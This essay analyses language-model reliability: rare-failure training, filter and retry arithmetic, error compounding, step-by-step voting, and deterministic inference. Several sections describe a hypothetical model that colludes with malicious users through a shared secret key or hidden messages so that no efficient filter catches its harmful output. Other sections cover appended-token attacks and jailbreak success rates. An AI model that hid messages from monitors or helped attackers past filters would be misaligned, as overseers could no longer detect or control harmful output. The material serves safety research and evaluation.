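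The larger tests used models with 135 million and about one billion parameters, which wrote up to 20 and 100 tokens respectively. The researchers trained them on 20,000 prompts, some of them designed to provoke bad answers. They could not list every bad output in these tests, so they counted an answer as bad if the reward model scored it near the bottom of its range.

Training a model harder against rare failures usually makes its typical answer somewhat worse. To compare methods, the researchers trained each one with several settings and plotted the average reward, less a penalty for drifting from the original model, against the share of bad answers to new prompts. RePULSe gave better combinations of the two for the larger model, and for the smaller model where the share of bad answers was low. It did so with half as many updates to the main model, because half of its samples went into finding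 bad answers. It also seemed more resistant to an attack that searches for ten tokens to append to a prompt, although the researchers ran this attack on only ten prompts.

RePULSe's advantage depended on training for long enough. With a weaker penalty for drifting, the models had more room to improve, and ordinary reinforcement learning with four passes through the prompts did much better than RePULSe with two. Zhao and colleagues also expect the search for bad answers to be harder when a model rarely gives them at the start, because the second model then has little to learn from. Anyone who stole a capable second model would have a model trained to write harmful answers.

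These tests could not measure failure rates as low as the one in a million that motivates the paper, because the researchers tested each trained model on at most 50,000 answers. By the 3/n rule, even zero failures in 50,000 answers would be consistent with a true rate of up to six in 100,000. The same reward model also steered the training and decided which answers counted as bad. If it gives high scores to some kind of harmful answer, RePULSe won't search for that kind and the test won't count it as a failure.

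### What a filter lets through

Let p be the probability that the model drafts something bad. The filter has two error rates. It misses a bad draft with probability m, and it blocks a good one with probability f, a false alarm. Each draft then meets one of four fates:

| | Filter accepts | Filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Bad draft | pm | p(1 − m) |
| Good draft | (1 − p)(1 − f) | (1 − p)f |

If the system redraws whenever the filter blocks a draft, users see only the accepted ones. The bad share of what they see is therefore

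pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If p = 10^−3 and m and f are both 10^−2, then 1,000 of every million drafts are bad, and the filter passes 10 of them. It also passes 989,010 of the 999,000 good drafts. The bad share of what gets through is therefore 10 in 989,020, or about 10^−5, a hundred times lower than without the filter. The filter blocks 9,990 good drafts along with 990 bad ones, so 91% of what it blocks is harmless.

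The filter multiplies the odds of a bad draft, p/(1 − p), by m/(1 − f), where m is the share of bad drafts it misses and f is the share of good drafts it blocks. False alarms have little effect on safety while f is small, but blocking half of all good drafts would double the odds that a remaining draft is bad, compared with blocking none. The filter improves safety only if m is less than 1 − f.

The weak point in this calculation is m, which should be the share of *this* model's bad drafts that the filter misses. Testers usually measure something else, such as the share it misses in a standard collection of bad texts, and the two can differ widely. If half of the model's bad drafts come from a misconception that the filter shares, perhaps because both learned from similar text, the filter misses all of those. If it also misses 1% of the rest, m is about 0.5 and the bad share of accepted outputs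 is about 5 × 10^−4. The filter then only halves the rate of bad outputs, leaving it 50 times higher than the figure from the standard collection.

Measuring m, the share of the model's own bad drafts that the filter misses, takes many samples. To support a claim that m is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 of these bad drafts, and the filter must catch all of them. If the probability of a bad draft is p = 10^−3, the model has to write about 300,000 drafts to produce that many, and the tester has to identify the bad ones without relying on the filter.

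Training and filtering can also overlap. If a developer uses the filter's verdicts as the training signal and succeeds completely, the model stops writing anything the filter would catch. In the example, its rate of bad drafts falls from 1,000 in a million to 10. But the filter misses all 10, so m is now 1 and the bad share of what users see is still 10^−5. The benefits of training and filtering multiply only if the two use different standards, or at least make different mistakes.

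The rule for handling blocked drafts also matters, particularly under attack. Suppose a hostile prompt raises p to 90%. If the system redraws until the filter accepts something, 8% of its final answers to that prompt are bad. If it refuses after the first blocked draft, only 0.9% are. At p = 100%, a system that redraws without limit always ends with a bad answer, after about 100 drafts on average, while one that refuses after the first blocked draft gives a bad answer 1% of the time. Retrying is harmless on ordinary prompts, where it mostly recovers from false alarms, but a run of blocked drafts is evidence that something is wrong with the prompt.

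### Harmful text that no filter can recognise

The discussion so far has been about how much a given m matters. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a developer cannot always build a filter with a small m.

Their main theorem concerns filters that read the user's prompt before the model does. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a way of generating hostile prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the hostile prompts from the innocent ones. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that seal a message quickly but take a fixed, much larger amount of computing to open, which extra processors cannot speed up.

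Two further theorems cover a model that cooperates with malicious users. If the model and its users share a secret key, the hostile prompts get past every filter with a realistic amount of computing power, even one that runs longer than the model. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The same holds if the model instead publishes a public key, provided public-key encryption is secure. Most cryptographers accept these assumptions, though nobody has proved them.

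The theorem on output filters shows that, given a harmless model, there is a second model, about as fast, whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the harmless model's outputs. This theorem too relies on time-lock puzzles, and it covers filters that run for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues also consider filters that may reword a prompt instead of rejecting it. They find that these fail in a similar way if a hidden watermark in the text could survive the same rewording.

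They conclude that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, so no set of outside filters can substitute for a model that judges well. This broadly agrees with Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle, and they direct it partly against a proposal to have one AI vet the actions of a more powerful one.

The theorems show that some models defeat every efficient filter, but not that any existing model does. Ball and colleagues call the behaviour of the models in their main proof contrived, but note that cryptographers have seen seemingly theoretical problems become practical ones. In 2016, thieves took over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network by exploiting a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity.

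The result on outputs also depends on the harm being impossible to recognise by reading the text. That may well be true of a business plan with a subtle bias or a long program with a hidden flaw, but not of abuse or a payment above a fixed limit, which are easy to check for. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

The theorems fall well short of establishing the conclusion. They rule out a guarantee that works for every model, but a filter without a guarantee may still have an m of 1% on the model it guards. They also don't show that judgment inside a model would do better, since a model that decodes secret instructions already has an internal defect. They do give a reason for caution with a model from an outside supplier, because testing it only through its prompts and answers may not be enough to build a safe filter around it.

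### Errors that compound

The arithmetic so far treats an answer as a single draw. Long answers and long tasks consist of many steps, and a small chance of error at each one adds up. LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this the centre of a case against language models in slides for a talk at Harvard. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

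P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time. Halving e only doubles the length an answer can reach before its chance of being correct falls to the same level. On his slide, LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs "doomed" and says the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign. He repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

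The algebra is not in dispute, but it depends on assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

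LeCun's argument depends mainly on its first assumption, that the error rate e_t stays constant. Here e_t is the chance that token t takes the text out of the set of correct answers, given that the text was still in it. By LeCun's definition, leaving the set is irreversible, so P(correct) is exactly (1 − e_1) × (1 − e_2) × … × (1 − e_n), whether or not the errors are independent. If e_t shrinks as 1%/t^2, even an endless text has a 98% chance of staying correct.

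The definition of a correct answer matters too. For most purposes, an answer that contains a slip and then corrects it is fine, so the text never left the set of correct answers. In a LessWrong discussion, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, one participant bases the whole rebuttal on this point. A model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer, detect the error and revise it, so its chance of error can go down as well as up. Miranda represents this as text moving between an on-track and an off-track state. If the text leaves the track with probability 1% per step and returns with probability 10%, its chance of being on track levels off at about 91% as it gets longer. Miranda suggests fitting both curves to a system with a strict checker, such as one that verifies mathematical proofs, but does not report any results.

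A defender of LeCun in the same discussion worried instead that each token a model adds takes its context a little further from the human-written text it learned to continue. If a model writing chess commentary wrongly claims that a queen has been captured, it treats the claim as true and makes more mistakes. The defender played chess against GPT-4 and found that it made legal moves until about 30 moves into the game, then lost track of the pieces. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also describes later tokens building on a corrupted beginning as a cause of declining quality.

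Errors could then grow faster than in LeCun's formula. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes earlier mistakes as raising the failure rate at step t to roughly q × (1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate with a clean context and c is the effect of past errors. With q = 0.1% and c = 1%, the rate would reach 14% by step 500. The paper offers this as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

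Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that accuracy falls more slowly than exponentially as text gets longer. They divide tokens into a few key ones, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and a large remainder that grammar and context nearly determine. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are key, with an error rate of 1%, and the rest are always right, the answer is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had that error rate. But if key tokens stay at 9% of the text, the decay is still exponential, only 11 times slower. It is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, and they hypothesize that it does. They acknowledge that their work is a synthesis of other people's findings and that nobody has measured all its quantities together.

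### Voting at every step

Even if errors do compound, an operator can lower the rate at which each step goes wrong. The simplest way is to ask several copies of the model for each step and take the majority answer. If each copy errs 1% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three goes wrong when two or three of them do, with probability 3 × 0.01^2 × 0.99 + 0.01^3, or about 0.03%. Over 1,000 steps the effect is dramatic:

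| Copies voting on each step | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,000 steps go right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.0% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 99.97% |

Seven copies cost seven times as much as one. They make the system about 23,000 times more likely to finish without a mistake.

The idea is as old as the computer. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts, and he included the part that counts the votes. Suppose each majority counter fails with probability ε and takes the outputs of three earlier parts that each fail with probability η. Its output is then wrong with probability

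ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η^2 − 2η^3)

With ε at 1%, repeated voting holds the error rate at about 1.03%, however many layers the machine has. The rate can't go below 1%, because the last vote counter can itself fail. If ε is above one sixth, this kind of voting doesn't work however often it is repeated, and the error rate approaches 50% as layers are added.

Ordinary software can count identical answers from language models almost without error. But if another language model has to decide which answers agree, or which is best, it is as fallible as the models that wrote the answers, and the figures in the table no longer hold.

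Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. According to earlier results they cite, leading models solve the puzzle reliably with up to five or six disks, and then their success rate drops to zero. The researchers used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

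The MAKER system used a separate model call for each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. No call included the task's full history, so an earlier error could affect later steps only through a wrong position. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write long reasoning before it answers.

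MAKER collected answers for each move until one had k more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong ones agree, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

MAKER used k = 3. Answers of normal length had a measured error rate of roughly one in 1,000. At that rate, a vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion times, and the whole task has a 99.9% chance of finishing without an error. The chance would be 35% with k = 2 and about 10^−456 without voting. MAKER completed all the moves correctly.

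At this error rate the voting takes just over three valid answers per move, or about 3.2 million in all. The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a billion-step task would need k = 4 instead of 3. Splitting the task finely keeps the cost down, because votes must match exactly and two long sequences of moves seldom do. With an error rate of 1%, giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would multiply the total cost by about 23,000. Meyerson and colleagues estimated beforehand that GPT-4.1 mini would complete the whole task for thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models they compared, though other models had lower prices or lower error rates.

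The puzzle suits the method unusually well. Each position has one correct next move, the prompt supplies the strategy, and software can compare two moves exactly. A few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle. The researchers acknowledge this and say they wanted to test the ability to carry out instructions separately from the ability to devise a plan. Most work people would want from an AI agent requires both abilities and rarely divides into steps with a single correct answer.

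### Mistakes that all the voters share

Voting removes errors that differ from copy to copy, but not errors that all the copies share, such as those caused by an ambiguous instruction or a false belief from training. Suppose that each copy still errs independently on 1% of steps, but that on one step in 1,000 the wording misleads all of them. A majority vote of seven copies then completes 1,000 steps without error 37% of the time, instead of 99.97%, and seventy copies would do no better.

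Arbuzov and colleagues call the two kinds of error idiosyncratic and systematic. Sampling several lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer raised one model's score on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, because the incorrect lines of reasoning went wrong in different ways. Voting helps little when the model never learned a fact, since every sample has the same gap. Arbuzov and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance which kind of error a task will produce.

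Voting makes errors more likely when the model usually picks the same wrong answer. If it picks the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move 60% of the time, and voting continues until one move leads by three votes, the right move wins only 23% of the time.

MAKER showed signs of this problem. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every move, there would have been at most one or two such moves, but there were many more. One move took 18 rounds of voting to settle, for no apparent reason. The researchers reduced these shared errors by discarding every answer that was too long or wrongly formatted, instead of repairing it. Answers longer than about 700 tokens had an error rate near 10%, apparently because the model became confused as it went on. Discarding answers hardly changed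 the average error rate, so most of the benefit came from having fewer shared errors.

Before the full run, the researchers compared two runs over the same 10,000 random moves and found no move that both got wrong. This is limited evidence that runs rarely make the same errors. At one error in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors, and there could be no overlap among so few even if a quarter of all errors were shared.

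For harder cases, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each voter or using different models. Letting the voters discuss the answer first could instead spread one voter's mistake to all of them. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which treats MAKER as an example of splitting a task and checking each part, leaves debate between models out of its main theory because the messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

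A hostile prompt is also a shared cause of errors, because every copy receives it. This is why choosing the best of several answers gave so little protection in Wolf and colleagues' framework.

### How much the third premise adds

If "the AI" includes the training, the filter and the vote, then anything that lowers the failure probability happens inside the system. Premise 3 then means only that the whole system must be safe, which is close to a truism.

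The premise would be a stronger claim if it meant that the model must handle bad thoughts and outputs itself. Ball and colleagues support this for one situation, in which an untrusted model is more powerful than its filter and harm is hard to recognise. MAKER is a counterexample from a different situation, where a small model made mistakes at an ordinary rate and a simple program around it removed every one. The program needed no judgment because the right move was nearly always the most common one. Whether the model must do the handling itself therefore depends on how easily something outside it can check the answer, and nobody yet has a check for open-ended work that is both easy to run and reliable.

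A system can also have undesired thoughts without producing undesired outputs, which the premise doesn't account for. If a rejected vote counts as an undesired thought, the MAKER run had thousands of them. At an error rate of one in 1,000, about 3,000 of its 3.2 million votes named a wrong move, but no wrong move was ever made in the puzzle.

A deterministic model with a systematic failure needs a filter as much as one that samples, so the premise doesn't depend on randomness, although its "therefore" suggests that it does. Voting even relies on the copies giving different answers. MAKER drew its first vote on each move at temperature 0 and the others at 0.1. If every vote had used greedy decoding on the same prompt, the answers would have been practically identical.

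## What changes when the randomness is removed

MAKER needed some randomness, because copies that always agree cannot correct one another. The LessWrong commenter suggested that a deterministic design might instead eliminate the problem. The simplest test is to remove every source of randomness from an ordinary language model, which takes more than setting the temperature to 0, and see what happens to its failures.

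### Why temperature 0 still varies

Greedy answers changed from run to run in Larsen's tests because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Computers round after every addition, so a different order can give a different total. Why the order changes still needs explaining.

The operations a language model uses to produce text almost never depend on which of a graphics processor's cores finishes first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same bits every time. Varying answers are therefore usually not caused by cores finishing in an unpredictable order and adding their results as they arrive, which is a common explanation.

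Other people's requests change the order of addition. A server processes the requests that arrive together as one batch. If the batch is small, the software splits each long sum among several cores so that none are idle. If the batch is large, each core computes whole sums. Someone who sends the same prompt at a busy time and at a quiet time may therefore get slightly different scores and, if two tokens are nearly tied, a different word. The server would repeat its results exactly if it received the same set of requests again, but a single user can't control that.

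Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The fix is to make the order of addition independent of the batch. The software always splits a sum of 1,000 numbers into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, rather than letting the number of pieces depend on how busy the cores are. With programs rewritten in this way, all 1,000 answers were identical. Running a model so that the same input always gives exactly the same output is called deterministic inference. It was slower in a separate test on a smaller model. Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds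 with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some improvement.

Besides batches, the number and version of the graphics processors change greedy answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is greatest in models that write out long reasoning, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows.

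### What serving software offers in 2026

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. vLLM, its main open-source rival, has one too. Speed is the main obstacle to using these modes. According to *LLM-42* (2026), if one of eleven simultaneous requests needs a deterministic answer, the whole batch has to use the slower deterministic programs, and throughput falls by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why operators largely confine deterministic inference to debugging and verification.

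Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRun* that such programs cut throughput by up to 74%. Their own system keeps the fast standard programs but controls the batch size. It processes each prompt alone, then generates text in batches of exactly 256 requests, filling empty places with dummy tokens. It ran 15% to 324% faster than vLLM's deterministic mode. When only one request is active, though, the system wastes 255 places and runs slower than vLLM's deterministic mode.

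The existing deterministic modes also give repeatable results only in some conditions. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, changed the batch, cut prompts into pieces of different sizes, made the software reuse or repeat earlier calculations, and compared the raw scores bit by bit. Three of the four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang matched every time with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B. A mismatch need not change any word of the answer, and the researchers do not claim that each one is a bug. Their own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also used proof-checking software to show that its design gives repeatable scores under stated assumptions, but not that the scores are correct. Vosti is still slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang.

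Deterministic inference is now achievable for a fixed model on a fixed machine, though it has drawbacks, and neither CoRun nor Vosti guarantees the same answer after the hardware or software version changes. It doesn't require greedy decoding. Qin and colleagues define a system as deterministic if requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random-number generator get the same scores and tokens. They note that an engine that always returned zeros would also satisfy this definition. The commenter's premise therefore depends on what the fixed answers are like.

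### Fixing the seed

A program that samples has two inputs, the user's text and the seed, and once both are fixed nothing is left to chance. This makes it possible to lay out everything the program could do in a table, with a row for each prompt and a column for each seed. In this invented example there are four prompts and five equally likely seeds:

| Prompt | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Failure probability |
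|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bad | good | good | good | good | 20% |
| B | bad | bad | good | good | good | 40% |
| C | good | good | bad | good | good | 20% |
| D | good | good | good | good | good | 0% |
| Share of prompts that fail | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 20% on average |

A system that draws a new seed for every run picks a random cell from the prompt's row. If the prompts are equally common, it fails 20% of the time. A system with a fixed seed always stays in one column, where it may fail on half the prompts or on none. The average failure rate across the columns is also 20%, because both averages count the same four bad cells out of twenty. The same holds for any number of prompts and seeds, and for prompts that are not equally common if we weight the rows by how common they are. So an operator who picks a seed blindly and keeps it should expect the same failure rate as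 with sampling.

Since the columns average 20%, at least one must be at 20% or below. So for any mix of prompts, some deterministic system does at least as well as the random one. This supports the commenter's premise, but it is much less useful than it sounds because somebody has to find the right seed.

If a model fails on each of a million prompts with a probability of one in 1,000, and the failures under different seeds are unrelated, nearly every seed will fail on about 1,000 of the prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. The best of 1,000 seeds would fail on about 900. Finding it would require judging a billion answers and would cut the failures by only a tenth. On prompts outside the test, the chosen seed would be no better than any other.

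Like greedy decoding, a fixed seed stops an attacker from getting a new answer by repeating the same prompt. But the attacker can reword the prompt, and each wording has its own fixed answer. If each wording has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the bad answer, a million wordings have a 63% chance of producing it at least once, the same as a million repeats of one prompt under sampling.

### One seed for every input

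An operator might hope for a seed with no bad cells, and the table has two, seeds 4 and 5. At least one such seed must exist whenever the prompts' failure probabilities sum to less than 1. That sum is the expected number of failing prompts under a randomly chosen seed, and it would be at least 1 if every seed failed on at least one prompt. Here it is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.8. If prompt D failed under seeds 4 and 5, the sum would be 1.2, and every seed would have a bad cell.

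With N possible inputs, the sum is below 1 if every failure probability is below 1/N. This guarantees a clean seed, but it isn't necessary. Prompt B fails 40% of the time, above one in four, and the table still has clean seeds because the other prompts fail rarely enough to keep the sum below 1. The computer scientist Leonard Adleman used this argument in 1978 to show that, for each input length, some fixed circuit of reasonable size, with good random numbers built in, can do the work of a fast randomised algorithm.

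The condition is very demanding for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible twenty-token prompts, so the guarantee needs a failure probability below about 10^−94 on every one of them. In Adleman's setting, an algorithm can achieve this by repeating its calculation and taking a majority vote. If each run errs at most 1% of the time on every prompt, 135 independent runs are enough to bring the vote's error probability below 10^−94. But a model that usually gives the same wrong answer to some prompt fails the condition, and voting can't fix that.

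The theorem also guarantees only that a clean seed exists. To confirm that a particular seed is clean, someone would have to check every prompt or find a proof that covers them all.

### Greedy decoding moves the failures

Greedy decoding is a different kind of determinism because it changes the probabilities, where a fixed seed only picks one outcome from them. Take a reply that depends on a single choice between a good token and a bad one. If the bad token has a probability of 49%, greedy decoding never picks it. At 51%, greedy decoding picks it every time. Whether this helps depends on how the risk is spread over the prompts:

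| 1,000 prompts, each sent once | Bad answers, sampling | Bad answers, greedy |
|---|---|---|
| All have a 10% chance of a bad answer | 100 | 0 |
| All have a 49% chance | 490 | 0 |
| All have a 51% chance | 510 | 1,000 |
| 100 have a 60% chance, the rest none | 60 | 100 |

Greedy decoding removes the failures to which the model assigns a low probability, and there may be very many of these. It is the best simple fix for a model that is nearly always right but occasionally samples a stray token. But it also makes the failures to which the model assigns a high probability happen every time. With two options, greedy decoding can at most double the total number of failures, because a prompt can fail under it only if its chance of failure under sampling was at least half.

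The limit is weaker when there are more options. Suppose the bad token has a 30% probability and seven acceptable tokens have 10% each. Sampling gives a bad answer 30% of the time, but greedy decoding always does, because the acceptable tokens split the other 70%. The same thing happens with whole answers, because a model can often express the right answer in many ways and make a particular mistake in only one way.

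A prompt like those of Wolf and colleagues can also push the bad token across the threshold. It is hard to predict whether greedy decoding will lower a real model's failure rate. In Larsen's tests of four models, harmful answers were no more common at higher temperatures.

### Random failures and systematic failures

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures, as engineers who design railway signals or chemical plants have long done. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a component degrades, whereas a systematic failure, such as one caused by a programming mistake, keeps recurring until someone changes the design.

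Random faults and design faults call for different defences. Engineers can estimate how often a relay sticks and fit a spare, since two relays seldom stick at the same moment. A spare copy of a faulty program does not help, because it has the same fault. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch, when a number in its navigation software exceeded the space allotted to it. The backup navigation computer ran the same software and had already failed for the same reason.

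When a language model samples its outputs, some of its failures resemble random hardware faults, such as a sticking relay. They occur unpredictably, but an operator can estimate their rate by repeating the prompt, and a majority vote among several copies can correct them. Under greedy decoding, every copy fails on the same prompts in the same way, so voting does nothing, just as a backup unit didn't help the first Ariane 5 rocket when the same software error shut down both units.

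Removing the randomness also makes a system easier to test. If a greedy system under deterministic inference answers a prompt correctly once, it will keep doing so until someone changes the model or the machine, so one run per prompt is enough to check a list of 10,000 important prompts. A system that samples would need about 3,000 clean runs per prompt, under the 3/n rule, to support a failure probability below one in 1,000 on each prompt, or 30 million runs in all.

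The analogy is imperfect because relays stick when they wear out, whereas a language model's flaws come from how its developers trained it. If training leads the model to assign a probability of one in 1,000 to a wrong dose, every copy has that flaw. How many patients get the wrong dose over a year depends on the design, and the random draw determines which ones. So even failures that look random have a systematic cause, and removing the draw doesn't eliminate it.

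### Whether greedy tests hide the risk

A greedy test can miss failures. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer but the greedy answer is safe, the test detects no risk. Someone who generates 16 random answers to that prompt has a 15% chance of seeing a harmful one. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes this point central to a broad case against deterministic inference. The paper argues that deterministic inference hides both what models can do and what they might do wrong, and that greedy safety tests make models look more robust than they are.

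Their main evidence compares the share of attack prompts that succeed under greedy decoding with the share that succeed at least once in eight sampled answers. A few of the seven models show the pattern:

| Model | Greedy answer harmful | At least one of 8 samples harmful | Share of the second figure that greedy testing misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 30% | 55% | 45% |
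| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 6% | 32% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 3% | 28% | 89% |

According to these figures, greedy decoding misses the largest share of risk in the models that look safest under it. But it isn't clear that anyone measured the figures. Joshi and colleagues describe tests on standard collections of attack prompts, yet they use the phrase "our simulations" in this table's caption and call the figures in a similar table on reasoning "simulated values". Until they explain the wording, the table is better treated as an illustration.

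Even if these figures were measurements, they would compare one attempt with eight. If 28% of prompts produce a harmful answer within eight samples, the chance that a single sample is harmful could be as low as 4%, close to the greedy system's 3%. For Phi-2, the single-sample figure could be as low as 16%, far below the greedy 60%. The eight-sample figure is the right one for an attacker who keeps trying or a product that shows several drafts, but it is a poor guide to the risk for a user who asks once.

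The paper also defines the greedy answer as the most probable complete answer, a mistake that matters to anyone using its formulas. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which can lead to a different answer. Suppose the first token is X with a probability of 60% or Y with 40%. After X, ten endings are equally likely, so each complete answer that starts with X has a probability of 6%. After Y, only one ending is possible, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding picks X and ends up with a 6% answer. If that answer is harmful and all the others are fine, a greedy system fails every time on this prompt, while sampling fails 6% of the time.

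The other mistake is treating one random sample as a greedy run. In the formula 1 − (1 − q)^k for the chance of at least one harmful answer in k samples, the paper labels k = 1 as greedy evaluation. But one random sample is harmful with probability q, while the greedy answer to a given prompt is either always harmful or never harmful. If q = 2%, switching from one random sample to the greedy answer changes the chance of harm from 2% to 0% if the greedy answer is safe, or to 100% if it isn't. A worked example in the paper also counts the greedy answer as the first of 16 random ones.

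These slips favour the paper's thesis. The paper splits prompts into those where the greedy answer is harmful and those where only some sampled answer is harmful, and it assumes that prompts in the first group nearly always produce a harmful sample too. This almost rules out prompts on which greedy decoding does worse than sampling, so the calculation was bound to show that greedy tests understate the risk.

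The paper actually criticizes greedy evaluation, and its title names the wrong target. Thinking Machines Lab's deterministic programs fix the order of addition but let whoever runs the model decide how tokens are chosen. When Zhao and colleagues checked that CoRun gave repeatable results, they sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a fixed seed. A tester can therefore run a prompt under 1,000 different seeds, count the harmful answers, and still reproduce each one exactly. Joshi and colleagues themselves say exact repeatability is essential for some purposes, including regression tests (which check that a change hasn't broken what worked before) and analyzing past incidents.

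### Replay, audit and debugging

Suppose a shop's AI assistant wrongly denies a refund. The log contains the assistant's reply, but to find out why it denied the refund, an engineer has to run the same case again, then remove one sentence of the instructions and see whether the denial goes away. If the failure has a probability of one in 1,000 and the system draws new random numbers each time, the engineer needs about 700 runs for an even chance of seeing it again. With a recorded seed and deterministic inference, the first run reproduces it. The engineer can then tell whether removing the sentence changed this outcome, but needs to test many seeds to tell whether it made denials rarer in general.

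Qin and colleagues point out that, without deterministic inference, recording the seed is not enough to reproduce a request, because the result also depends on the server's load and the stored calculations the request reused. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) makes the same point about the programs that run on graphics processors, and describes itself as the first work to require repeatable results under changing batches when a language model writes such programs. The variation can be large enough to disturb comparisons between models. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gap between the best and worst scores on a task was up to 70% across repeated runs at supposedly deterministic settings.

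Audits become much simpler. A customer may want proof that a provider ran the model it advertised rather than a cheaper one. *DiFR* (2025) explains that with deterministic programs and fixed hardware, a checker can rerun the model and see whether the scores or tokens match exactly. Any difference is evidence of a change. The paper adds that real services use several kinds of processor and their own software, so an exact match is often unrealistic.

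Determinism can also help with training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the answers and another adjusts the model using the probabilities of those answers. If the two programs round differently, the second works with slightly wrong probabilities. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, this made the reward collapse partway through training. Making the two programs agree to the last bit prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

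All these uses help people find failures and show who was responsible. They make a system easier to repair, which can make it safer over time. But the commenter hoped that a deterministic system wouldn't need to deal with bad outputs at all.

### Whether a repeatable system is easier to trust

Chien and Danks (2025), in *Trustworthiness in Stochastic Systems*, define trusting a system as making oneself vulnerable to it because one has good reason to expect it to act in support of one's values. Randomness makes such reasons harder for users to find. If a system does something unusual once in 10,000 outputs, a single user may never see it and will conclude too much from a run of good outputs. A friend's good experience is also weaker evidence, since the system may behave differently for the next person.

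One remedy they consider is to give every user the same output for the same input, but they reject it as a general solution. Users would lose the variety that helps them explore a problem, and a fixed answer can look like the only right one. If a model assigns 51% probability to one diagnosis and 49% to another, greedy decoding gives the first every time. A doctor who asks five times to check gets the same diagnosis each time, which may seem reassuring. With sampling, the five answers would probably disagree, and the doctor would learn that the case is uncertain.

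Another remedy is to let users set the amount of randomness themselves. Chien and Danks think a single setting is too crude, because someone might accept variation in the wording but not in how the system interprets the question. They also think many settings would overwhelm people.

One proposal is to count only the variation that matters to the user. A user who just wants a picture of a grilled cheese sandwich doesn't care if the bread differs from one picture to the next, but will care if the picture shows two slices of grilled cheese with a kitten between them. Variation caused by something the user doesn't know about also counts. A robot that makes sandwiches and stops working in hot weather is deterministic, but to an owner who has never heard of the limit, it seems to stop at random.

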